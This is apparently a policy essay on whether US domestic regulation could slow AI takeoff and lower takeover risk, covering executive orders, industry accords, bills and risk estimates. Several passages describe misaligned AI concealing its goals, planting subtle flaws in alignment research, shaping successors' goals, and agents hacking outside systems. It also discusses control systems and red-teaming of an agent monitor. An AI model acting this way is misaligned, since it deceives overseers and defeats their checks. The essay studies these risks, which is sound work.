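Time before takeoff has some advantages of its own. A mistake with a weak model does less harm, and a researcher hired today would have a few years of experience by 2029. How much people know about alignment when takeoff begins may matter as much as how long takeoff lasts. An early delay would give them time to learn more, though they would have to learn from weaker models.

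Extra time may be most valuable during a period described in *The Checklist*, an essay on what Anthropic would have to do to succeed at safety. In this period, AI greatly speeds up both capability and safety research but still works in mostly human-like ways that people can loosely follow. According to the essay, the period will probably begin gradually and may end abruptly. A government could miss it by trying to save its whole lead for the last possible moment, but if it used it all as soon as AI became useful, it might have nothing left for the models that followed.

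### Handing safety research to AI

Companies hope to use AI for much of the safety work. OpenAI says it is pursuing automated research partly because an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. It adds that this doesn't make rapid self-improvement desirable, and that the decision to go ahead must depend on whether people can stay in control.

The alignment strategy in AI 2040's Plan A also relies on AI labor. 80,000 Hours describes the steps:

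1. Developers build strong control systems, in which independently trained AIs monitor one another and teams of testers keep trying to defeat the safeguards.
2. They use better data, redesigned training and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to make AIs that are as good as top human experts, and honest and cooperative. They don't yet have a guarantee that these AIs will behave well in every situation.
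3. They put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment.
4. The AIs help to develop systems that people can understand more thoroughly, or even prove safe.

Under Plan A, the world can wait at any step for as long as it needs. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. But he finds it plausible that they could do it in a few years with a billion aligned AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people.

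The plan works only if the AIs doing the alignment research are trustworthy, which is what that research is supposed to achieve. An AI with goals of its own could design its successor to share them. It could do excellent work for months and then leave a small error in the result that mattered most. Even an AI with no bad intentions might produce whatever its supervisors were likely to approve, so the research would look finished when it wasn't.

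People could check some of the work. Suppose AIs produce 1,000 results, five of which contain a deliberate flaw, and reviewers choose results at random and recognize every flaw they see.

| Results the reviewers check | Chance they find at least one flaw |
|---|---|
| 50 | 23% |
| 100 | 41% |
| 500 | 97% |

If the same reviewers get twice as much time for the same 1,000 results, they can check 100 instead of 50. But if the AIs use that time to produce another 1,000 results with five more flaws, the reviewers still check only 5% of the work. With ten flaws to find instead of five, they are more likely to catch the AI planting one, but they also miss more. A slowdown therefore helps most when it limits how fast AI produces work that people have to rely on.

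Partial trust may be enough for some tasks. An AI can search for cases in which another model misbehaves, and people can confirm each one by reproducing it. An AI can also write monitoring software for engineers to inspect. Companies could get a lot of useful work this way from models they wouldn't trust to design a successor. Having AIs from different developers check each other's work would help too, as long as similar training hadn't given them the same flaws.

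The hardest safety research to hand over to AI is work whose quality nobody can easily judge, such as a theory of why a model will remain honest once it is much smarter than its overseers. A company with only two months left to check such a theory might have to choose between trusting the AI and letting a rival go first. With two years left, it could ask independent groups to try to refute the theory and test its predictions on several generations of models.

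### Why a few months may be too few

Kokotajlo thinks a few months probably won't be enough, even with expert AI help, and that a year probably won't be either. The main reason he gives in his interview with 80,000 Hours is that some failures stay hidden until it is too late. A smart, misaligned AI that understands its situation might conceal its goals until it no longer has to. Developers can't simply test for every such failure, so they can't count on quick, reliable feedback.

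He also expects interruptions. There may be several changes in how people build AI before superintelligence, each with many training runs, and developers may have to restart several times. In a hypothetical example, a company has five stages of development left and, at each one, a 40% chance of finding a serious fault and losing three months to a restart. On average, it would lose six months.

| Delay available | Chance that it is enough |
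|---|---|
| 3 months | 34% |
| 6 months | 68% |
| 9 months | 91% |
| 12 months | 99% |

A government that planned for the average would still run out of time in about a third of cases. It would then have to give up the lead or let the company continue with a known fault. A company that noticed only half of its faults would lose only three months on average, so its development would look smoother than a more careful company's.

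Kokotajlo's other reason is that safety takes extra resources, which he compares to the cost of seat belts and airbags. If a safer training method needs 50% more compute to reach the same level, a run that would have taken four months takes six on the same chips. A company that expected such delays at every level would have to plan for a longer takeoff from the start.

He also argues from experience that deep unsolved problems are rarely solved in three months. This is weaker evidence, because nobody has had a large workforce of fast AI researchers to help. At ten times the usual speed, three months might produce two and a half years of research. But some experiments take a fixed amount of time, and people still have to understand the results before they act on them.

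### The case for testing and correcting along the way

The alternative is to fix each problem as it appears. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, asked why companies couldn't keep learning from each incident and making the next one less likely, as OpenAI would presumably do after its agents broke into Hugging Face. If faults usually show up in weaker models first, developers can correct them before they become catastrophic. Small, frequent steps would give them more chances to notice a fault than one large step.

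If that is right, a modest delay could be enough. Suppose ten more generations of models separate today's AI from superintelligence, and each needs three extra weeks of testing and repairs. The total delay is 30 weeks, or about seven months, so a government with an eight-month lead could allow it and still be ahead. Companies would have to spread the time across the generations, because seven months of testing at the end would not help with a fault that an early model had passed on to its successors.

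The industry has begun to work this way. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this. The exercise shows that outsiders can find problems in weeks and a company can respond quickly. But a monitoring system is much easier to inspect and repair than a model's goals.

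Testing and correcting models also depend on seeing what went wrong. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. If that continues, the same three weeks of testing will reveal less with each generation, and developers will need more time or better methods.

Researchers can practice finding hidden failures by training a model to have a secret goal and asking another team to discover it. If teams keep succeeding as models improve, a few extra months spread across the remaining model generations may be enough. If they start to fail, a longer delay helps only if researchers use it to develop better methods for finding hidden goals.

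## Whether a government would impose and enforce such rules

Plan C requires a government to impose expensive rules on powerful companies and enforce them for months or years. By December 2026 the US government had shown that it would step in when a particular model alarmed it. But no federal law limited how fast a company could develop AI, and most of the companies' commitments were voluntary.

### Early access to new models

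In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI, saying that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). On June 2 he signed a revised version. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the signing as a victory for officials such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over a faction led by David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump. Trump changed course in less than two weeks and could do so again.

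The order set up a voluntary framework for models that are very good at hacking. The law firm Taft explains the steps in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Officials design classified tests and decide how well a model must perform to count as a "covered frontier model." A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get access, and help officials choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, according to another law firm, Pillsbury. The order expressly rules out using this part to create a mandatory license.

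The framework is poorly suited to preventing a takeover. A model that was excellent at designing training methods but mediocre at hacking could speed up takeoff without qualifying for the framework. The 30 days also come just before release, by which time a company may have been using the model in its own research for a while. The policy commentator Dave Kasten, quoted in Transformer, points out that Anthropic had used Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it.

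The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president to release it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the government treats similar models alike.

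### The order that withdrew two models

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. About two weeks later the department let listed organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees regain access, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The models returned on July 1, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards.

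The reasons for the order remain disputed. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* reports that officials acted after another company said it had gotten around Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and at least one security researcher considered the work ordinary defensive research.

On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress doubts that the limit was voluntary, since OpenAI had just watched the government punish a rival. By July 8 the administration had approved a broad launch.

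The government kept Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days and delayed OpenAI's broad launch by about 12 days. Both delays were far shorter than the two months Plan C requires, and the government did not tell either company to stop training. The order to Anthropic did restrict internal use, but it barred employees based on their nationality, regardless of what they were using the model for.

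It is also difficult to hold back one company while its competitors sell something similar. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* makes this point about the June order. A rule covering every American company would avoid part of the problem, but Chinese models would still be available.

### The September accord

On September 29 leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

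1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from the people doing all this work.

The accord goes further than the June order because it covers models in training. In December a White House task force and the companies agreed on a schedule (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31 each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

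The auditors have no deadline. The standards are also internal, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company met a standard that was far too low.

Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described it as only "a start," while Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. On the day of the signing, Basu adds, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord gives nobody outside the company the power to make executives act on such warnings.

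The table compares federal policy in December 2026 with what Plan C would require. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, made the testing agreements in the first row with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the agreements.

| What Plan C needs | What the United States has | Is it binding? |
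|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Up to 30 days' access before release, if the developer offers it, and testing agreements with five companies | No |
| Outside audits | A promise by six companies to hire auditors | No |
| Power to stop or slow training | No general power, though export controls have stopped a release | Only the export controls |
| Penalties | None in the accord, but fines or prison for breaking export controls | Only for exports |
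| Rules on internal use | A promise to monitor models during training and deployment | No |

### Whether the president could order a slowdown now

Anthropic complied with a letter and OpenAI with a request, so it may seem that the president could order a slowdown today without a new law. If the Commerce Department can block public access to a model, perhaps it can also limit every company to using 10% of its compute for research.

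The letter's legal basis was shaky even for the restrictions it imposed. According to the Harvard Law Review, the department cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it restricted foreign nationals from all countries. The department didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Anthropic had a plausible defense, because the export rules exempt some software that is already widely available.

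Even a sound export control is the wrong tool for slowing AI development. It restricts who may receive a technology, while a compute cap restricts what a company's own staff do with its chips. If a quarter of a company's researchers were foreign nationals, an order could lock them out of the newest model, but the rest could still use it to build the next one. The June order cut off Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell who its users were, so a company with good identity checks could keep its American customers under a similar order.

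Just Security argues that the courts would immediately block a mandatory permit for AI models unless an existing or new law authorized it. The president might try the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry for national defense. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on large training runs. But reporting is a much smaller demand than giving up most of a company's research compute, and a judge might doubt that a law meant to increase production lets a president restrict it.

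The Constitution could also limit what Congress does. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. A limit on chips looks easier to defend than a ban on publishing a model, because it restricts a resource rather than what people can say. The duty to publish safety research might be harder to defend, since a company could object that the government was forcing it to speak.

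A president therefore has considerable informal power but little clear legal power. If the White House asked the six companies to pause for two weeks, they might well agree, because fighting the government would hurt them more than the pause. If it asked them to give up nine-tenths of their research compute for a year, at least one would have a strong reason to sue, so a slowdown that has to last through takeoff needs an act of Congress.

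### What Congress might pass

The most developed bill is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a 269-page draft in June. Transformer called it the best and most serious AI safety bill yet. The bill would give CAISI $100 million a year and have it license independent auditors. Every frontier developer would have to hire one to check whether the company was following its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough to deal with catastrophic risks.

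The draft would have let companies ignore the auditor's advice, but a Trahan aide told Transformer that the bill as introduced would make them do whatever the auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. That change would bring the bill close to Plan C. If an auditor concluded that a training run was too dangerous to continue, the company would have to stop it. The auditor would make much the same judgment as under Lifland and colleagues' risk ceiling, but the government wouldn't set a numerical limit on risk.

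In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. Many safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed the bill. Leicht thinks the trade is worth it because the government would start building expertise now instead of waiting for a better bill. Transformer expected the bill to fail because House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were skeptical too.

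Anthropic has been promoting its own bill. Politico published a confidential draft on October 16, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

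Requiring the government to show that a catastrophe is "imminent" could keep it from acting early enough on takeover risk. Suppose a company's model is six months away from being able to take over, and the company can't reliably tell whether the model's goals are safe. The time to slow down is now, but the government would struggle to show that a catastrophe was imminent. By the time it could, the model might be helping to run the company's security. Congress could let the government act on serious risks that are further off while still requiring a court's approval, which protects companies from a vengeful president.

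The Center for American Progress proposes a middle option in which Congress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but the government would have to disclose the restriction, a court could review it, and Congress might be able to overrule it. The group describes two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they take over in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, in its post-election analysis *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, found that industry-backed campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety ones did well. It judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though AI didn't seem to decide many races.

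Trump would still have to sign a bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. Even a law passed quickly might take effect too late. If Congress passed a law in September 2027 and an agency took 15 months to write the rules, they would take effect in December 2028. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that companies will have automated AI research by then.

### Support and resistance

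July's *Pacing the Frontier* letter is strong evidence that some AI company employees are concerned about how fast AI is being developed. It is weaker evidence that they support Plan C, because the letter called for an international effort and some signers might oppose limits that applied only to American companies. Its thousand signatures also don't show what the rest of the staff think.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, matters for a different reason. Anthropic would lose research time under the waiting period he proposes for new models. Transformer reports that Anthropic had already called in June for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But a leading company may also gain from a rule that slows everyone equally, so its support doesn't prove that the rule is good.

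Companies have welcomed mild measures more readily than strong ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the June order, according to Fortune (2026). When the government restricted GPT-5.6 a few weeks later, OpenAI said it didn't believe such a process should become "the long-term default," according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the accord, has donated to Leading the Future, a political group that favors faster AI development, though OpenAI says it doesn't direct the group's activities. Anthropic has backed a rival network.

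Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, the Associated Press reported, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly endorsing a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

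Antitrust suits threaten a company-led slowdown much more than Plan C. If four companies agree among themselves to train smaller models, customers can complain that competitors have conspired to sell them a worse product, whereas companies that do so on Congress's orders are obeying the law. Fear of such suits makes cooperation without a law riskier, which strengthens the case for legislation.

The most common argument against such rules is that they would help China. RANE warned after the June restrictions that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies win in both developing and selling AI. The concern about sales applies to limits on release, but not to most of Plan C. A compute-share rule would move chips from research to customers, so American companies could sell more of their current models abroad. The concern about development does apply, and its seriousness depends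 on how strict the rule is. By the compute estimates discussed earlier, a 15% cap would roughly preserve the American lead, while a 5% cap would eliminate it.

### What the states and Europe have managed to pass

State legislation is the best evidence of what American legislators will accept, because states have tried several versions. CSIS compared these with the European Union's AI Act and found that the strictest proposals failed, while the modest ones, which resemble what companies already do, became law.

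| Measure | Outcome | Outside audits | Developer must be able to shut a model down |
|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 1047 | Governor vetoed it in 2024 | Required | Yes |
| California S.B. 53 | Became law in 2025 | Optional | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Became law in 2025 | Optional | No |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | State approved it in 2026 | Required | No |
| EU AI Act | Became law in 2024 | Not required | No |

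Earlier versions of both S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act included audits, but legislators took them out. They also gave up on shutdown requirements, which even the negotiators of the EU AI Act had not seriously considered. The EU law covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws, but it is no closer to limiting how fast a company develops AI.

This record counts against Plan C, though most of it predates the incidents of summer 2026. Illinois approved an audit requirement after California and New York had both backed away from one, so legislators' views may be changing. A federal regulator could also build on the modest laws, which require companies to publish safety plans and assess risks. The RAISE Act also requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

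The Trump administration has been working against state AI laws. In December 2025 the president signed an order that created a task force to challenge them in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with burdensome ones. If federal law overrode state laws without replacing them, AI companies would have fewer binding duties than they have now.

### Too few experts

Assessing a frontier company takes skilled people, but not very many. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's work. If three assessors each examined six companies every month, and each update took a quarter as much work as METR's assessment, there would be 216 assessments a year at about seven weeks each, or roughly 1,500 weeks of work. About 32 people could do that much work in a year.

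The $100 million a year in the Obernolte-Trahan draft would easily pay for the 32 people needed. Finding them will be harder, because they must understand frontier training, own no shares in the companies and be willing to turn down the salaries those companies offer. All six companies also have to hire an auditor in the same few weeks of December. There are few auditors to choose from, so some companies may end up with one that has never examined a frontier company.

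The European Commission has turned to outside experts for help enforcing the AI Act. Transformer reports that it appointed a 60-member scientific panel, which includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The panel can advise on what to look for, but part-time advisers can't watch a company's computers every day.

Even a regulator with expert staff also depends on what companies tell it, unless it has the power to investigate. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that voluntary reports have not been enough. Arnold wants companies to be required to report incidents, and the government to be able to investigate serious ones and see how companies use their models internally.

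### Capture by the companies

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, which invites companies to shop for a lenient one, a practice Anthropic has warned about. The Obernolte-Trahan licensing system would help, because CAISI could withdraw the license of an auditor who was too lenient.

Officials may also have a financial reason to be lenient. Transformer reported in June that ten Trump administration officials might hold up to $43.8 million in SpaceX or xAI stock, and that senior officials had discussed having the government buy stakes in the major AI companies. OpenAI was seeking funding in September at a value of about $1.4 trillion, so a 5% government stake would be worth about $70 billion. A rule that reduced the company's value by a tenth would cost the government about $7 billion on paper, and the officials who imposed it would have to explain the loss.

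An intelligence agency that relies on the newest models also has a reason to want better ones soon, which could bias its decisions as a regulator. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos for offensive hacking, and its director decides which models count as covered under the June order. Congress could reduce the conflict by letting an agency that doesn't use the models in its own operations decide how fast companies may develop AI.

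### Political favoritism

The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic shows why many people distrust a government with power over AI companies. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, the Defense Department had been fighting the company since February and trying to label it a "supply chain risk." The Center for American Progress grants that the restriction may have been legitimate. But because the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell a real safety decision from a reprisal. The group imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family has invested in, or who gives his own party early access to a model before an election.

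The distrust is bipartisan. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concluded that the voluntary program was really a system of compulsory approval. A uniform compute limit would be harder to abuse than these case-by-case decisions.

Exemptions could still bring the favoritism back. Suppose Congress capped research at 10% of each company's compute but let the president exempt national security work. If two companies of the same size had each been using half their compute for research, and the president exempted one, it could use five times as many chips for research as the other. The other companies would then press for exemptions of their own, and the cap might last only a few months.

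### Moving the work abroad

A company could try to escape the law by moving its research to another country. Under a 5% cap, the company with 1 million chips could use 50,000 of them for research. If the law covered only datacenters in the United States, the company could move 100,000 chips abroad and use them all for research. It could also use 5% of the 900,000 chips that stayed, for a total of 145,000, almost three times the intended limit.

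Congress could stop a company from avoiding the cap by moving abroad if it applied the cap to everything the company owns or rents, in any country. The company might then set up a separate foreign firm, so the law would also have to cover any firm the company controls or shares its models with. The United States could also require developers that sell to American customers to follow the cap, much as the EU already regulates American developers that sell in Europe.

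Large datacenters are hard to move quickly, and the United States controls exports of the chips they use. Researchers can move more easily, and a few dozen of the best could take their knowledge of training methods to a country without such limits. They would still need a huge number of chips to reach the frontier, and the countries most able to supply those chips are American allies or China. A government that wanted its limits to last would therefore have to ask its allies to adopt similar ones before the researchers started to leave.

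## How much takeover risk would remain

According to the estimates in Lifland's supplement to AI 2040, an AI takeover would be more likely than not even if Congress passed strict rules, the government enforced them and the companies stayed in the country. The table gives these estimates as Hamamoto reported them in October 2026. Plan C as defined here is labeled C+ in the table.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
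|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B, sabotage | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% |
| C+, domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C, company-led slowdown | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| D, race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

Each percentage is Lifland's median across different ways of carrying out a plan, assuming someone attempts it starting in early 2029. The percentages are rough judgments, not the output of a tested model. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

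The figure for Plan C covers both mild and strict laws, and a strict, well-run law should bring the risk below the median. *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a legal risk ceiling meant to bring the total risk down to about 40%.

Lifland estimates that takeover risk is 75% in a race, 55% under domestic regulation and 28% under a verified slowdown. Domestic regulation would therefore remove about a quarter of the risk, and going on to a verified slowdown would remove about half of what remains.

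Most of the gain from the first step doesn't depend on a law. A company-led slowdown brings the risk down to 60%, although it lengthens takeoff by only about five weeks. Regulation adds nearly five more months but lowers the risk by only five more points. Extra time therefore can't be the main reason a company-led slowdown is less risky than a race, though rounding may explain part of the pattern. A likelier reason is that a company that chooses to slow down already takes the danger seriously, so it would also spend more on safety and act on warning signs. A law can't easily make a reckless company take that care, even if it makes the company wait.

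### Why the authors disagree

AI 2040 tells a Plan C story in which the leading company pauses only briefly, and its authors also estimated the takeover risk in that story. Hamamoto reports that Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at about 70%, Lifland and Dean at about half, Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. Their estimates for a race run from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo).

If a slowdown never causes a takeover that a race would have avoided, each author's two estimates divide the possible futures into three groups.

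| Possible future | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control even in a race | 10% | 25% | 55% |
| Humans keep control only with a slowdown like the one in the story | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Humans lose control either way | 70% | 50% | 20% |

The middle row hardly varies. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt are at opposite ends of the group on the overall danger, yet both expect a short slowdown to prevent a takeover in 20% to 25% of cases. A legislator could support such a slowdown without deciding which of them is right.

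They differ much more on what a treaty would add. The authors' estimates of takeover risk under Plan A all lie between 19% and 30%. A treaty would therefore lower the risk from the Plan C story by at least 40 percentage points on Kokotajlo's estimates, but by at most one point on Greenblatt's. Yet *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Greenblatt as calling Plan A "the best plan anyone's written up." Greenblatt may favor it partly because of other dangers, such as war or dictatorship. The estimates may also be hard to compare, because the authors made them for different purposes and under different assumptions.

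Much of the spread probably comes from different beliefs about how hard alignment is. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but doesn't expect developers to have that time on the present course. That fits his estimate, which stays high under a short slowdown and falls steeply under a long one. Someone who thinks methods close to today's will mostly work would expect many companies to succeed even in a race, which fits Greenblatt's estimates.

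Estimates of the remaining risk also depend on how fast takeoff is expected to be. Suppose two forecasters agree that, to get alignment right, developers need 15 months between the automated coder and AI capable of takeover. One expects an unrestrained takeoff to last 12 months, so a three-month delay would be enough. The other expects it to last four months, so developers would need an 11-month delay, which is more than most estimates of the American lead would allow.

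### How likely each plan is

Five of the authors estimated the chance that each plan will happen. Their estimates range from 8% to 25% for domestic regulation, 10% to 20% for a company-led slowdown, 8% to 15% for sabotage and 3% to 15% for a verified slowdown. All five consider a race the most likely. Larsen puts it at 50%, and the others put it between 25% and 30%.

These odds change, and Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt Plan A by the time he spoke to Lawfare in August. The next table combines the midpoint of each range in Hamamoto's October version with Lifland's risk estimates. The remaining 10.5% probability is for other plans, including an indefinite halt.

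| Plan | Chance it happens | Happens and humans keep control | Happens and AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | 9% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| B, sabotage | 11.5% | 5.75% | 5.75% |
| C+, domestic regulation | 16.5% | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| C, company-led slowdown | 15% | 6% | 9% |
| D, race | 37.5% | 9.4% | 28.1% |

Across these five plans, the chance of takeover is about 61%. No author holds exactly this view, because the table combines several people's odds with one person's risk estimates. But the table shows why other plans matter even to people who want a treaty. A treaty is so unlikely that about four-fifths of the futures in which humans keep control don't include one.

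Alexander argues along these lines in *Against SURA*, whose title refers to the strategy "stop unilaterally, raise awareness." Alexander wants people to work for a global pause but also to prepare for a world without one, and accuses some campaigners of sacrificing the second aim for tiny gains in the first. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejects much of the essay but calls this its strongest point, and replies that many actions, such as warning the public, help with both aims.

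The same figures can help someone decide what to campaign for. Shifting one percentage point of probability from a race to domestic regulation lowers total takeover risk by 0.2 points, while shifting it to a treaty lowers the risk by 0.47. A campaign for domestic regulation therefore reduces risk more than a campaign for a treaty if it can shift at least 2.4 times as much probability. If domestic regulation had a one-in-three chance of leading to a treaty, its expected takeover risk would fall from 55% to 46%, and the campaign would need to shift only about 1.6 times as much.

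### Forecasts have moved since July

An early-2029 start now looks late. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before November, even the shortest forecast in the group, Kokotajlo's, gave only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

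They changed their forecasts because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculate that, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up AI progress by an amount that the AI 2027 scenario doesn't reach for another five months.

If the new forecasts are right, the takeoff might already be over by the time a government began Plan C in 2029. If it began in 2027 instead, it would have fewer trained auditors and less experience with the rules. Lifland's 55% risk estimate is probably too low for a Plan C adopted in those conditions. But the risk from a race has probably risen too, so the benefit of the rules could have grown or shrunk.

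Other researchers have given alarming estimates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks there is maybe a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI will keep people from living normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a war. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade.

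These numbers are hard to compare with Lifland's. An AI takeover might leave most people alive, so someone could put the chance of takeover at 55% and the chance of extinction much lower. Hubinger's estimate also has to account for whatever governments may do over ten years, while each of Lifland's is conditional on one plan.

### Power in few hands

Humans could keep control of AI and still end up with a bad future. Lifland's estimates for Plan C imply a 20% chance that humans avoid a takeover but don't get a great future, assuming that no great future follows a misaligned takeover. That chance is 15% for a race and 30% for a verified slowdown, partly because a takeover is less likely under a slowdown.

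The AI Futures Project expects that if companies align their AI, one person or a tiny group will control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. The systems would offer their owners options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. Limits on how fast a company develops AI don't determine whom the finished AI obeys.

Some of the rules would still help. For example, outside auditors could look for signs that a company was training its models to be secretly loyal to the chief executive. But they would be working largely alone, whereas under Plan A research would be open, so competitors could also notice a suspicious training method.

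Slowing the leading company might also let its American competitors catch up. If four companies had similar models, none could easily dominate the others or the government. But the risk of an AI takeover could rise, because one could start at any of the four companies.

A separate danger is that a president could misuse AI. Under Plan C, the president would have to control several companies to do this, instead of Plan B's single project. But an official who can stop a company's research could threaten to do so unless the company hands over its best model. Court review weakens that threat only if the courts act before takeoff is over.

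In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a response to Alexander's company-led version of Plan C, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects to the whole approach of staying ahead. He thinks it is much the same as racing to dominate, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys build the dangerous technology first. He favors acting in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

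The objection is weaker against domestic regulation, because elected officials would set the rules rather than the companies that profit from AI. But it still applies between countries. If China also adopted Plan C, each government would slow down only as far as its lead allowed, and only one of them could have a lead.

### War

AI 2040 argues that a race would carry too high a risk of a third world war. Domestic rules could make other countries less afraid but would lengthen the dangerous period.

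If each month of takeoff carried a 0.5% chance of a major war, the total risk would be 5.8% for a 12-month race and 8.6% for an 18-month takeoff under Plan C. The rules would have to reduce the monthly risk by a third to keep the total the same. Published audits might do that early on, but probably not in the last few months, when an American company was about to finish first.

### A foreign project that loses control first

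Domestic rules mainly reduce the risk from domestic AI. If the American government slows its companies for too long, a foreign company may be the first to build a system capable of takeover, and it might have taken few precautions.

In this invented example, extra time makes American AI safer but raises the chance that a foreign company builds powerful AI first. The last three columns show total takeover risk for different levels of risk from the foreign company's AI.

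| Extra time | Risk if an American company is first | Chance a foreign company is first | Total if foreign risk is 90% | Total if foreign risk is 75% | Total if foreign risk is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 5% | 76% | 75% | 74% |
| 6 months | 55% | 15% | 60% | 58% | 55% |
| 12 months | 45% | 50% | 68% | 60% | 50% |

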